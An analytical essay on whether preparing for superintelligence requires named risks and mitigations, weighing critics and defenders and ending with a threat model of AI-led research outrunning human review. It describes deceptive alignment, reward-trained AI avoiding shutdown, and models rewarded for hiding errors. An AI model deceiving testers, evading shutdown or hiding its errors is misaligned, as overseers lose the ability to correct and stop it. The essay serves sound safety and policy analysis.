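# Does preparing for superintelligence require named risks and mitigations?

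## The objection and what it asks for

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that clearly outperforms all humans at nearly every cognitive task. Some researchers, company heads and legislators want societies to prepare for it now, through safety research, new laws, international treaties or an outright ban. Critics object that such preparation has no focus until somebody names the risks and the measures that would reduce them. Defenders reply that researchers have already named many of both, and that some work must begin before the details are known. The disagreement matters most to people deciding whether to fund or vote for a particular proposal.

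No superintelligent system exists, and writers define the term differently. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, require only that a system exceed humans across most domains. Other critics reject the concept. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". A columnist for ITWeb, a South African technology news site, worries that the word lumps distinct capacities, such as recall, reasoning and sound judgement, into one property that engineers can simply increase. This is a stronger objection to the word than to preparing, because one can describe a dangerous system by what it can do, such as break into a bank or evade a shutdown, without ranking all minds on one scale.

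An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Few dangers are that severe. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two sceptics of AI doom, describes a 2025 study in which the research organisation RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, so a danger can deserve a great deal of preparation without being existential.

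Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop it. The Breakthrough essayists find misalignment incoherent too, because people use the word for both a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and one that disobeys by hacking a website to find an answer. They have a point about usage. It helps to call the bioweapon case misuse, since a person supplied the harmful aim, and to keep "misalignment" for aims nobody supplied.

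Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud and surveillance. AlgorithmWatch also investigates the working conditions of people who train AI and the spread of data centres into European communities. Investigators can document these harms case by case. Much of the disagreement arises because nobody can do that for superintelligence.

### Four things a critic may want

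A critic who calls a proposal unspecific may be asking for any of four things. The most obvious is the harm, meaning who suffers and how. The second is the steps that lead to the harm. (A threat model describes the harm, the steps and the conditions each step needs.) The third is the mitigation, a measure that would make the harm less likely or less severe. The fourth is the limits of that measure, meaning the cases in which it fails or does not apply. A proposal can specify the harm but not the mitigation, or the reverse, and finding out which part is missing saves a lot of argument.

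In the year-2000 computer problem, engineers knew the cause, the harm, how one would lead to the other, and what would fix it. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a program could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. The harm was wrong bills, failed payments and halted services. For example, a bank's program that subtracted 95 from 00 to find the age of a 1995 loan would get minus 95 years instead of 5. Engineers could widen the date field to four digits, or keep two digits and have the program read low numbers as years from 2000 onward. The second fix was cheaper, but engineers knew from the start that it would expire. A program that reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 goes wrong again in 2030.

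Even then, nobody knew beforehand how many systems would fail, or how badly. Knowing the four things does not tell anyone how likely failure is. The ITWeb columnist recalls predictions of a "computer-induced apocalypse", which arguably made a repairable fault appear beyond human control. The columnist wants people to ask of AI what engineers asked then: which failures can we prevent, what work does that take, and who must do it? These are good questions, but the year-2000 standard is hard to meet for superintelligence. Engineers could open a program and look at the date field, while a threat model for superintelligence has to rest on theory, analogy and tests of weaker systems.

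Most warnings fall somewhere in between. In December 2026 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, warned that new advances in AI, which it knew of from private disclosures, seriously endangered the security of information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and other companies urged organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, a kind of encryption that should withstand quantum computers. *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate*, a TechCentral.ie column, sees no convincing evidence that superintelligent AI will wipe out life on earth, but it takes this warning seriously. The warning came with a specific harm, AI that can break the encryption used by banks and governments, and a measure against it. Organisations could therefore act on it, even though the technical steps stayed largely private and the measure has limits. New encryption does not protect, for instance, files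 that were stolen under the old kind.

### How much the objection claims

A critic who thinks a proposal lacks specifics may conclude that nobody can evaluate it, that nobody should adopt it, or that it deserves no attention. People slide between these conclusions, often within a paragraph, but each conclusion needs a different reply.

Critics who say that nobody can evaluate a proposal are, in effect, asking for more information. The Breakthrough Journal essayists, for example, want to examine the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind precise-looking estimates of risk. A defender can supply the missing information or admit that nobody has it yet.

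The claim that nobody should adopt the proposal requires a further premise, that going without it is safer or cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor defend that premise for drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI. They argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that such interventions will make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. An essayist in the online magazine Persuasion, responding to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty to ban superintelligence, considers the solutions that people like Miotti often propose "both unrealistic and ineffectual". The essayist adds that a ban meant to stop AI from designing a deadly virus might also block the AI that could design the vaccine.

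More detail about the danger would not satisfy a critic who expects the remedy to fail. A defender instead has to compare what would be lost by adopting the measure if the danger is unreal with what would be lost by delaying it if the danger is real. A small research grant may easily pass this test even if a worldwide ban does not.

The claim that a proposal deserves no attention is the hardest to defend. People have to spend time building a threat model, so a critic who demands one and also objects to anyone working on it needs a separate reason to think the danger is impossible or extremely remote. Not every sceptic goes that far. A commenter in the 2015 forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") said that Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, thought people should talk about the risk but not act on it, because some risk existed and the public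 overestimated it.

### Who presses it and who answers

Narayanan and Kapoor base the objection on their forecast that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They also treat some catastrophic dangers as speculative risks, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research or observation could settle whether it is. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict computers would have been futile.

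Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, raises the objection against the Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 call for a ban. He expects superintelligence to arrive but still finds the proposal too vague to support. AlgorithmWatch's objection is mainly about priorities. Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously, but they argue that talk of superintelligence turns a speculative assumption into a given, which then constrains every other policy choice.

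*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claim that speculative risks can be treated as a separate category and given low priority, and the claim that nobody should prepare for risks that are not immediate enough. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), that some problems will arrive before superintelligent AI can help to solve them, so people must start on some solutions well ahead. They do name problems, and Müller and Spielkamp list several: autocracies that rely on AI, destructive new weapons, the governance of digital beings and races for resources in space. Müller and Spielkamp also complain that environmental damage is missing. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute,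 would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, much as drug makers do.

### Overpopulation on Mars

An older form of the objection comes from Andrew Ng, who in 2015 was building AI at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In *The case against killer robots*, a Splinter interview carried by Robohub (2015), he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Settlers might overpopulate Mars one day, and pollution might kill people there, but working on the problem now would not be productive. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that". He worried more about the effect of smart machines on jobs.

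The comparison caught on, and Ng kept using it. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains*, he applied it to "evil superintelligence" and pointed out that nobody had landed on Mars yet. By 2017, he was also arguing that hype about evil AI whitewashed the more serious issue of job displacement (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). This was an early version of the claim that worrying about future catastrophe distracts from present harms.

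Ng's remark combines a forecast with a complaint about method. He predicted that human-level AI was very far off at a time when, as he told his interviewer, translation programs had read more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people. That forecast looks much weaker now. His complaint was that he could see no task for a researcher to pick up, and it doesn't depend on the forecast, because how soon a danger will arrive doesn't determine whether anyone can do useful work on it now. The analogy also makes the case look easier than it is. Mars can't become crowded until settlers have landed and multiplied, which would give everyone on Earth a long warning, but it is disputed whether AI will give a similar one.

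### Why the question is live in late 2026

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". In remarks quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he said that models no longer lacked the intelligence to surpass people in every field, but still needed specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he also wrote that models would clearly be able to automate all of AI research. Such automation would allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of that process if nothing constrained it.

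The occasion was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had found with his company's Claude model. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that four machine checks of the formal proof all finished without errors the day before Wang's post, although mathematicians still lacked a complete account that a person could read. Giella (2026), by contrast, wrote in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that nobody had checked the work. The proof is strong evidence about AI in mathematics but much weaker evidence about fields where progress has to wait for experiments.

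Wang named a harm, loss of control, and sketched some steps towards it. He was vaguer about measures, calling for urgent progress on safety and security and "meaningfully different actions" from the industry's default path. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley who agreed with the thrust of the post, told his followers that Wang had given "no hint" of an alternative. Fithian's own proposal, according to Common Dreams, was to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China. Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, jokingly asked Wang not to leave everyone hanging, according to World Journal's *29歲富豪示警AI能幹人類千倍*. In a later post Wang pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model and to Mark Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to devote the "vast majority" of their computing power to customers rather than to self-improving AI. Zuckerberg's call is at least the beginning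 of a measure, though it sets no figure that anyone could check.

Other critics dispute the steps. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and the same month several Anthropic employees said that the AI they were building could kill billions of people. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, replied that nobody knows how to create a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and called recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" for people who would rather not discuss the engineering. He is right to ask for the engineering, but not knowing how to build superintelligence doesn't show that building it will take a long time.

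Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until federal safety regulations exist. Giella also mentions the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain a way to suspend or shut down their systems in an emergency. Congress may have to vote on both bills before anyone can settle whether Wang or Newport is right.

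## Deciding whether an uncertain risk justifies preparation

Legislators can rarely wait for experts to agree, so they need a way to decide which uncertain risks justify preparation. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor start with the kind of uncertainty involved. They compare an asteroid strike and a nuclear war, two risks to which people assign probabilities.

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Their observations so far were consistent with many possible orbits, and about one in fifty of those led to Earth. The asteroid was following only one of them, so if nobody intervened, the actual odds of impact were either 0% or 100%. The 2% reflected what astronomers didn't yet know, which philosophers call epistemic uncertainty. More measurements narrowed the range of possible orbits until astronomers could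 dismiss the impact.

An analyst might put the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%. Whether war happens depends on crises that haven't begun and decisions that leaders haven't yet faced. Narayanan and Kapoor call this uncertainty stochastic because it comes from how the future will unfold, and they think further observation is relatively unlikely to remove it.

Unlike nuclear war, YR4 was therefore a speculative risk in their sense, because the true risk might have been zero. Such a risk need not be far-fetched or small. An asteroid with a 60% chance of impact would also be a speculative risk if better measurements could still reduce that figure to zero.

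### Why they class misalignment with the asteroid

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. They illustrate it with the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI is told to make as many paperclips as possible and takes the goal literally. It works out that power and resources would help, and gathers both until it can turn everything on Earth into paperclips, including what people need to survive. This could happen only if the AI followed the instruction without common sense, it was able to gain power, and people let it influence important decisions.

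Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would trust an AI with important matters if it took instructions too literally. In their example, a robot's owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try AI on small matters before trusting it with large ones, so an over-literal system would fail long before it could do great harm.

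Deceptive alignment is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. A deceptively aligned system behaves well during testing and early use, then turns harmful once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. People who expect superintelligence reply that a system much cleverer than its testers would defeat both methods. The answer depends on facts about AI systems that researchers can investigate, so Narayanan and Kapoor put the danger in the same class as the asteroid YR4.

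The comparison with YR4 is limited because nothing people did affected the asteroid's path, whereas a future AI's aims will depend partly on who builds it, how they train it and how much of a hurry they are in. Even perfect knowledge of today's training methods would leave some uncertainty about what people will decide, as with nuclear war. Passing a safety test is also weaker evidence than an orbit calculation that rules out an impact, because a deceptively aligned system and a well-behaved one might give testers the same results. Researchers can still reduce the uncertainty by studying weaker models, but they may not be able to resolve it in advance the way astronomers did with YR4.

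### Does the distinction hold?

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project reply that the distinction is incoherent, and that relying on it would be a mistake even if it were coherent. Their case for incoherence begins with forecasts of nuclear war. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more. In another dispute, two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates that differed tenfold for the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war.

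Forecasters could start from the historical rate of one nuclear conflict in about 80 years. If the chance is 1 in 80 each year, it is about 27% over 25 years, which lies between the two Metaculus figures. But the AI Futures Project's forecasters point out that no reasonable person would rely on the historical rate alone. It would stay the same even if Vladimir Putin announced on live television that he was starting a nuclear war and pressed the button.

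The AI Futures Project's forecasters add that an all-knowing observer would put the nuclear danger and the AI danger each at either 0% or 100%, because the observer would know whether it was going to happen. The rest of us lack facts that could settle these questions, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon, or whether future AI systems will behave like agents, pursuing goals of their own over time. The forecasters admit that the AI case is harder than the nuclear one, but they think the difference is one of degree.

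Disagreement among forecasters matters less than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their definition depends on whether the true risk might be zero, and estimates of 16% and 40% are both far from zero. People can disagree about how likely a nuclear war is while agreeing that one could happen.

The all-knowing observer is a bigger problem. Such an observer would put the odds of every future event at 0% or 100%, so by this test even uncertainty about nuclear war is epistemic. Narayanan and Kapoor could repair the distinction by asking instead whether people know that each step towards the harm is possible. People know this for nuclear war, because the warheads exist, the missiles work, and the United States has already dropped two atomic bombs on cities. Nobody has comparable evidence for a catastrophe caused by a misaligned superintelligence, although incidents with AI agents in 2026 bear on some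 of the early steps. The difference is real, but it is one of degree, since evidence can accumulate one step at a time.

The repaired distinction also separates two questions that the word "speculative" runs together, as the table shows.

| Danger | Do people know that it can happen? | Could research settle the matter beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| YR4 hitting Earth in 2032, as things stood in early 2025 | No | Yes, and it did |
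| Nuclear war in the next decade | Yes | Probably not |
| Catastrophic misalignment | Experts disagree | Partly, though some evidence may come only from more capable systems |
| AI eroding social trust | It is plausible, but AI might also improve trust | Partly, mostly by observing AI in use |

The AI Futures Project's best example is the erosion of social trust, which Narayanan and Kapoor list among the harms that become far more important than the catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project agrees that this harm is plausible. But nobody has a precise model of it or is sure whether AI will strengthen or weaken trust, so it looks like a speculative risk by Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition.

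Their partial answer is that earlier technologies caused similar disruption. The Industrial Revolution, for example, brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality to fast-growing cities. This is good evidence that new technology can do social harm, but little evidence about AI and trust in particular. If people can reasonably worry about social trust without a model, the lack of a model is not enough reason to put misalignment last.

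### The comparison with COVID-19

The AI Futures Project's other reply is that people who set speculative risks aside will sometimes walk into a disaster. Its example comes from a column by the economist Tyler Cowen, published on 3 March 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading but most countries had seen few cases. Cowen described two schools of thought. "Growthers" extended the curve of the virus's spread in Wuhan and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" accepted the curve but noted that most of the world, most of the time, does not change very quickly. They thought the worst outcomes unlikely, "even if they cannot exactly say why". Cowen did not know which school was wiser, though he leaned towards the growthers.

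The people who predicted that COVID-19 would keep spreading were right. The AI Futures Project recalls that others dismissed the possibility of a pandemic because predicting one required assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as well abroad as it had in China. It argues that people should have noticed that the conditions for a pandemic were all present: a dangerous pathogen, already past containment, in a world connected by trade. It says they should have acted on that best guess instead of waiting for certainty that might come too late.

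Waiting can do a lot of harm when a threat grows quickly. If infections double every three days, 1,000 infections become 128,000 in three weeks. If a government spends those three weeks looking for proof, the measures that would have contained the smaller outbreak may no longer work. YR4 was different because an asteroid doesn't grow while people study it.

The comparison between COVID-19 and superintelligence is most persuasive to people who already find it plausible that more capable AI could cause a catastrophe. By March 2020, the virus existed and doctors were counting the sick and the dead. It was still uncertain whether other places would suffer as Wuhan had. Researchers can measure the growing abilities of AI systems, but people dispute whether those abilities would lead to catastrophe. Governments also knew from earlier epidemics that measures such as testing, isolating the sick and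 closing crowded places might help. COVID-19 is evidence that delay can be harmful, but not evidence about which measures would work for AI.

The AI Futures Project raises the objection that this is one well-chosen example, and mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. Its forecasters answer that they aren't defending every alarm. They ask only that people use the best tools available, such as expert judgement, risk-benefit analysis and common sense, and not treat deep uncertainty as certainty that they are safe.

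That request is reasonable and quite modest. It rules out ignoring a danger on the grounds that nobody can model it, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on the danger, and people have to bear the burden of false alarms. In early March 2020, stocking up on masks and tests would have been sensible even if the people arguing from base rates had a good chance of being right, but closing every school would have needed a much stronger case.

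### What the label is supposed to do

Narayanan and Kapoor never say outright that policymakers should ignore speculative risks. The AI Futures Project concedes that they "make no explicit recommendations" on this and that it is interpreting their position. Narayanan and Kapoor want more funding for research on AI risks, early warning systems, and legal protection for whistleblowers. They also want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. The AI Futures Project supports many of the same policies and describes the two groups as "maybe 75% allies".

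The remaining quarter concerns measures that would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology, especially measures that restrict people. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast requiring a licence to develop certain AI models with increasing funding for defences against AI risks. They hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think the case for catastrophic misalignment rests on such beliefs. The AI Futures Project asks whether they would apply the same standard to rules against entrenched bias and discrimination. The question is fair, because people also disagree about what counts as discrimination, and few would conclude that the state must wait for agreement before acting.

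The asteroid 2024 YR4 weakens the case for giving speculative risks the lowest priority. A 2% chance of impact prompted astronomers to keep measuring. Had the figure kept rising, governments would have had to consider sending a spacecraft to deflect the asteroid, perhaps while the true odds were still unknown.

How long they could have waited depends on when the asteroid would hit and how long a deflection mission would take. Suppose the impact is seven years away. If the mission takes five years to build and fly, astronomers can spend two years measuring before anyone has to commit. If it takes all seven, someone must start building immediately, with the estimated chance of impact at 2%, or give up on deflection. The fact that a danger is speculative is a good reason to investigate before acting, but only if the answer will arrive while the remedy can still work.

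People disagree about when superintelligence might arrive and how long preparing for it would take. The AI Futures Project wrote that AI would probably begin improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change. Nobody has shown how long it would take to build adequate safeguards. People who agree that misalignment is a speculative risk can therefore disagree about whether to start preparing now, and much of the apparent dispute over kinds of uncertainty is about timing.

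### Damage, knowledge and remedy

Philosophers and lawyers have long discussed the same problem under the name of the precautionary principle, often summed up as "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as one of the cases that motivated the principle. Regulators often disregarded possible dangers, such as lung disease from asbestos, because nobody had proved a causal link. By the time scientists established one, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

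Almost everyone accepts the precautionary principle as a slogan, but treaties and declarations state it in very different forms. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) reports the philosopher Neil Manson's finding that every version has three parts. The damage condition specifies the harm that an activity might cause. The knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the causal link between the activity and the harm. The remedy specifies what they should do once both conditions hold, from paying for research to stopping the activity.

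Changing any part of the precautionary principle changes what it requires. Under the version that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, if the threatened damage is serious or irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Turner and Hartzell explain that a company could take no precautions at all and still comply, provided it didn't give scientific uncertainty as its excuse. A version from the 1998 Wingspread conference is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to human health or the environment and calls for precautionary measures even where scientists have not fully established cause and effect. But it doesn't specify how much evidence is needed to establish a threat, who must act, or how much precaution is enough.

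A call to ban superintelligence fits Manson's scheme quite well. The damage is human extinction and the remedy is the ban, so most of the argument is about the knowledge condition. The weakest form of that condition requires only that extinction be possible. Manson calls the argument with this condition the catastrophe principle, and he rejects it with an objection that philosophers first made to Pascal's wager.

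Pascal, on this reading, recommended Christian belief as a precaution, because the bare possibility that unbelievers will suffer forever is reason enough to believe. Critics replied that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe only to be safe. The same reasoning would then support unbelief. Manson makes the parallel point that precautions might themselves lead to catastrophe in the long run. A ban on superintelligence might block a lifesaving vaccine, as the Persuasion essayist fears, or drive the work into secret military laboratories. If the bare possibility of catastrophe were enough to decide the matter, we would have to both impose the ban and reject it.

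Turner and Hartzell also see a difficulty with the natural response, which is to require more than a bare possibility of harm. If the precautionary principle requires very little evidence, every activity counts as a threat, and some of the supposed threats will be imaginary. For many years, for example, people thought that forest fires always harmed the environment, until ecologists found otherwise. But the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for if it requires a lot of evidence. Turner and Hartzell find no formulation that is both precise and plausible.

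Their difficulty is most serious for a single principle meant to cover every case. Someone judging a proposal can instead require more evidence when the remedy is more burdensome, so that a plausible story might be enough for a research grant but not for a worldwide ban. This is less elegant than a single principle, but people treat most other dangers this way, buying a smoke alarm on much weaker evidence than they would need to move house.

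Turner and Hartzell also distinguish four kinds of precaution. People can abstain from the activity, make the harm less likely, reduce the amount of harm, or arrange in advance to repair the damage. With AI, a developer could decide not to train a certain system, or could test it for dangerous behaviour before releasing it. A power company could keep manual controls so that an AI-assisted attack would do less damage, and a government could set up a compensation fund. Each option has drawbacks, including abstinence, and someone who calls for "precaution" hasn't said which to choose.

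Choosing the right precaution requires knowledge of causes. Turner and Hartzell ask how anyone could know which precaution is the most effective without some understanding of how the harm comes about, and critics of preparing for superintelligence ask much the same question. Abstaining from the activity requires the least such knowledge. A person who doesn't know which of several wires is live can avoid them all, and a country that doesn't know how superintelligence would go wrong can decline to build it. This may explain why people who can't describe the danger in detail are often drawn to bans. But a ban also gives up whatever good the activity would have done.

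### Arguments from bare possibility

Manson's objection defeats the crudest argument from possibility, but it doesn't justify rejecting all such arguments. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) asks when they should be taken seriously. He was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of very small devices, at a time when critics feared machines that could control minds or replicate themselves and enthusiasts hoped to cure major diseases.

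Hansson distinguishes decisions under risk from decisions under uncertainty, which people often confuse. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in roulette. Under uncertainty, they have no probabilities or only imprecise ones. He adds a third category, great uncertainty, in which people may not even know what their options are, what could follow from them, which experts to trust or how to value the results. He places most future technologies in this category, and notes that enthusiasts and critics alike tend to see the uncertainty in each other's predictions and play it down in their own.

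A mere possibility argument, in Hansson's terms, infers "we should not do A" from "A can lead to B" and "B would be bad". The positive version infers "we should do A" when B would be good. Some of these arguments are sound. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it might be loaded. He should put it down even though there is no reason to think it is loaded.

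Someone might also want to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because the devices might turn out to be toxic after years of use. Hansson finds this argument much less persuasive, because the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments. Patients might therefore lose a great deal if the research stops, whereas the visitor with the pistol loses nothing by putting it down.

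Mere possibilities are endless. Almost any action could start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war, and so could doing nothing. People who argue from possibilities therefore tend to err by considering only the ones somebody has happened to mention, or by picking the ones that suit what they already think. Hansson proposes two tests to correct these errors.

The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite outcome of the same action that is at least as plausible and important. Critics of nanotechnology warned that armies could use insect-sized flying robots to attack. Armies could also use them to gather intelligence, which might help to keep the peace if reliable intelligence on both sides makes war less likely. The critic might then say that terrorists could use the robots too, and a defender could reply that the robots would also make terrorists easier to find. Hansson doesn't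 settle the matter, but he argues that the exchange forces both sides to explain their assumptions. He adds in a note that an equally weighty good outcome only cancels the original argument and does not show that anyone should go ahead.

To apply the test of alternative causes, we look for ways that the same outcome, or one as important, could come about without the action. People objected that nanotechnology would create a "nano divide" between those with access to it and those without. But the world already has such divides in sanitation, food and medicine, and any useful new technology might create another, including whatever is funded instead of nanotechnology, so the objection isn't specific to nanotechnology. Hansson applies the same test to some of the enthusiasm for nanotechnology. It might provide a cheap way to remove salt from seawater, but so might biotechnology, so cheap fresh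 water is a reason to support research in general rather than nanotechnology in particular.

Alfred Nordmann, another philosopher who wrote about nanotechnology, was more hostile to speculation. In a 2007 critique, he objected to "if-then" claims that start from a possible device and conclude that a problem demands attention now. He argued that readers come to treat a mere possibility as inevitable by the end of the sentence, and that an imagined future takes attention away from the present. Müller and Spielkamp make much the same complaint about talk of superintelligence.

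The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that worrying about speculation is a distraction. She argued that an ethics that avoided speculation would leave scientific progress without guidance, and that ethicists should work on whatever is most valuable, even if it is neither current nor especially likely. Nordmann is right that conclusions drawn from an "if" remain conditional on it. But Roache also has a point, because an uncertain danger can justify preparation, just as the possibility of a fire can justify buying insurance. Her standard still requires thinking about likelihood, because nobody can tell which work is most valuable without some idea of whether the danger is real.

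### Hansson's tests on one claim about superintelligence

One argument is that nobody should build a superintelligent AI because it could escape human control and kill everyone. In Hansson's scheme, A is building the system and B is human extinction through loss of control.

The test of alternative effects involves looking for an opposite outcome. A superintelligent AI could also save everyone, for instance by designing a vaccine against a disease that would otherwise wipe out humanity. If we know only that both outcomes are possible, neither is more plausible than the other, and human survival is at stake in both. The two possibilities then cancel out, so the mere possibility of extinction gives no reason against building the system.

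A defender can rescue the claim by adding a mechanism. For example, developers might train a system by rewarding it for achieving goals. Such a system might have reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve anything while switched off, and if it could outthink its overseers, it might succeed. The claim then no longer rests on mere possibility, and critics can examine each step. The defender can also ask whether a specialised AI with no general abilities, or an ordinary laboratory, could design the vaccine just as well. If so, the benefit is no more specific to superintelligence than cheap fresh water was to nanotechnology, and supporters of superintelligence would have to name a benefit that nothing less powerful could provide.

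The original claim also has to pass the test of alternative causes, and whether it does depends on how A is worded. It passes easily as an argument against anyone building a superintelligent AI, because if nobody builds one, nobody can lose control of it. But most decisions are narrower. If A means that one country builds the system while a rival is close behind, extinction may be about as plausible without A as with it. The claim then gives that country much less reason to stop alone than it gives all countries to stop together. A supporter of stopping alone would need a further premise, such as that the rival would also slow down or would take more care.

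The harm, B, also needs to be specific. If it is only "a catastrophe", then nuclear war or a natural pandemic could cause it without any AI, and the claim has the same problem as the nano divide. The claim is strongest when its defender says who would build the system, what would happen and how.

A proposed remedy can fail the tests too, but neither its supporters nor its critics can settle the matter by showing only that a bad outcome is possible. For example, critics object that a ban could push development into secret military projects. Supporters can reply that armies have reasons to build AI in secret with or without a ban, so the critics must show that a ban would make such projects more likely or more dangerous.

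A danger that passes both tests isn't necessarily probable. Hansson presents them only as a first step, to remove weak arguments so that people can examine the rest in detail. The tests are more helpful for comparing remedies of different sizes. For example, a funder might pay researchers to find out whether advanced AI systems try to avoid shutdown, and under what conditions. This could backfire, perhaps by making developers careless after a reassuring result. But if the danger turned out to be unreal, the cost would be a few salaries and some computing time, and either way the results would help settle whether anything more drastic is justified. Astronomers kept measuring YR4 for much the same reasons.

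## Turning a general warning into named risks

The warning that "superintelligence could escape human control" is so general that critics can't test it against evidence and defenders can't tell which measures would help. Someone first has to write a threat model. A good one describes the harm, the steps that would lead to it and the conditions each step requires. It also lists signs that a step is happening and points at which people could intervene.

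A hospital, for example, might name the risk that a patient receives ten times the right dose of a drug. A doctor misplaces a decimal point, a pharmacist fills the order, and a nurse gives the drug. This can happen only if the ordering software accepts any number and the pharmacist is too busy to query the order. An unusually large order is a warning sign, and the hospital could make the software refuse doses above a limit. Anyone can challenge part of this account. If pharmacists catch every such order, the hospital should spend its money on some other danger.

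Threat models for superintelligence can't use records of past accidents, but the early steps they describe may involve existing AI systems, which people can measure.

### Research that outruns review

Anthropic's staff use Claude to write most of the company's code, and the people who review it have become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. When engineers speed up one part of a process, the parts they haven't sped up limit how fast the whole can go.

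Suppose writing code takes 80% of the time on a project and reviewing it takes 20%. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the project takes 28% as long, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would run only five times faster, because reviewing would take as long as before. To go faster still, a company has to review less carefully or hand the reviewing to AI as well. A company in a race therefore has a strong reason to weaken human review, even though it is a safeguard.

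The harm in this threat model is that people lose the ability to correct AI systems that are designing their own successors.

| Step | What it needs | A sign that it is happening | Where people could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems lead most of the research at a major company | They can plan and run experiments, and managers let them | Outside auditors find that AI leads a growing share of the work | Reserve some work, such as safety testing, for people |
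| AI produces more work than people can review | Output grows faster than reviewing, and the company won't let work wait | Reviewers spend less time on each change, or changes go in unread | Accept only as much work as people can review |
| A harmful flaw gets into the next model | A flaw arises, and both reviewers and automatic checks miss it | Reviewers miss errors that auditors plant as a test | Have outsiders test the model before it does any research |
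| The new model speeds up research and passes on the flaw | It is a better researcher, and the flaw survives further training | Progress accelerates over several models, and the same fault keeps returning | Go back to an older model |
| People can no longer correct or stop the systems | The company can't manage without them, or they can evade a shutdown | Shutdown drills fail | Keep shutdown controls that work without AI |

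The flaw could be an ordinary mistake in a scoring rule, which rewards a model for hiding its errors instead of fixing them. It doesn't have to be a plot by the AI. No step guarantees the next, so a company might leave a lot of code unread and be lucky.

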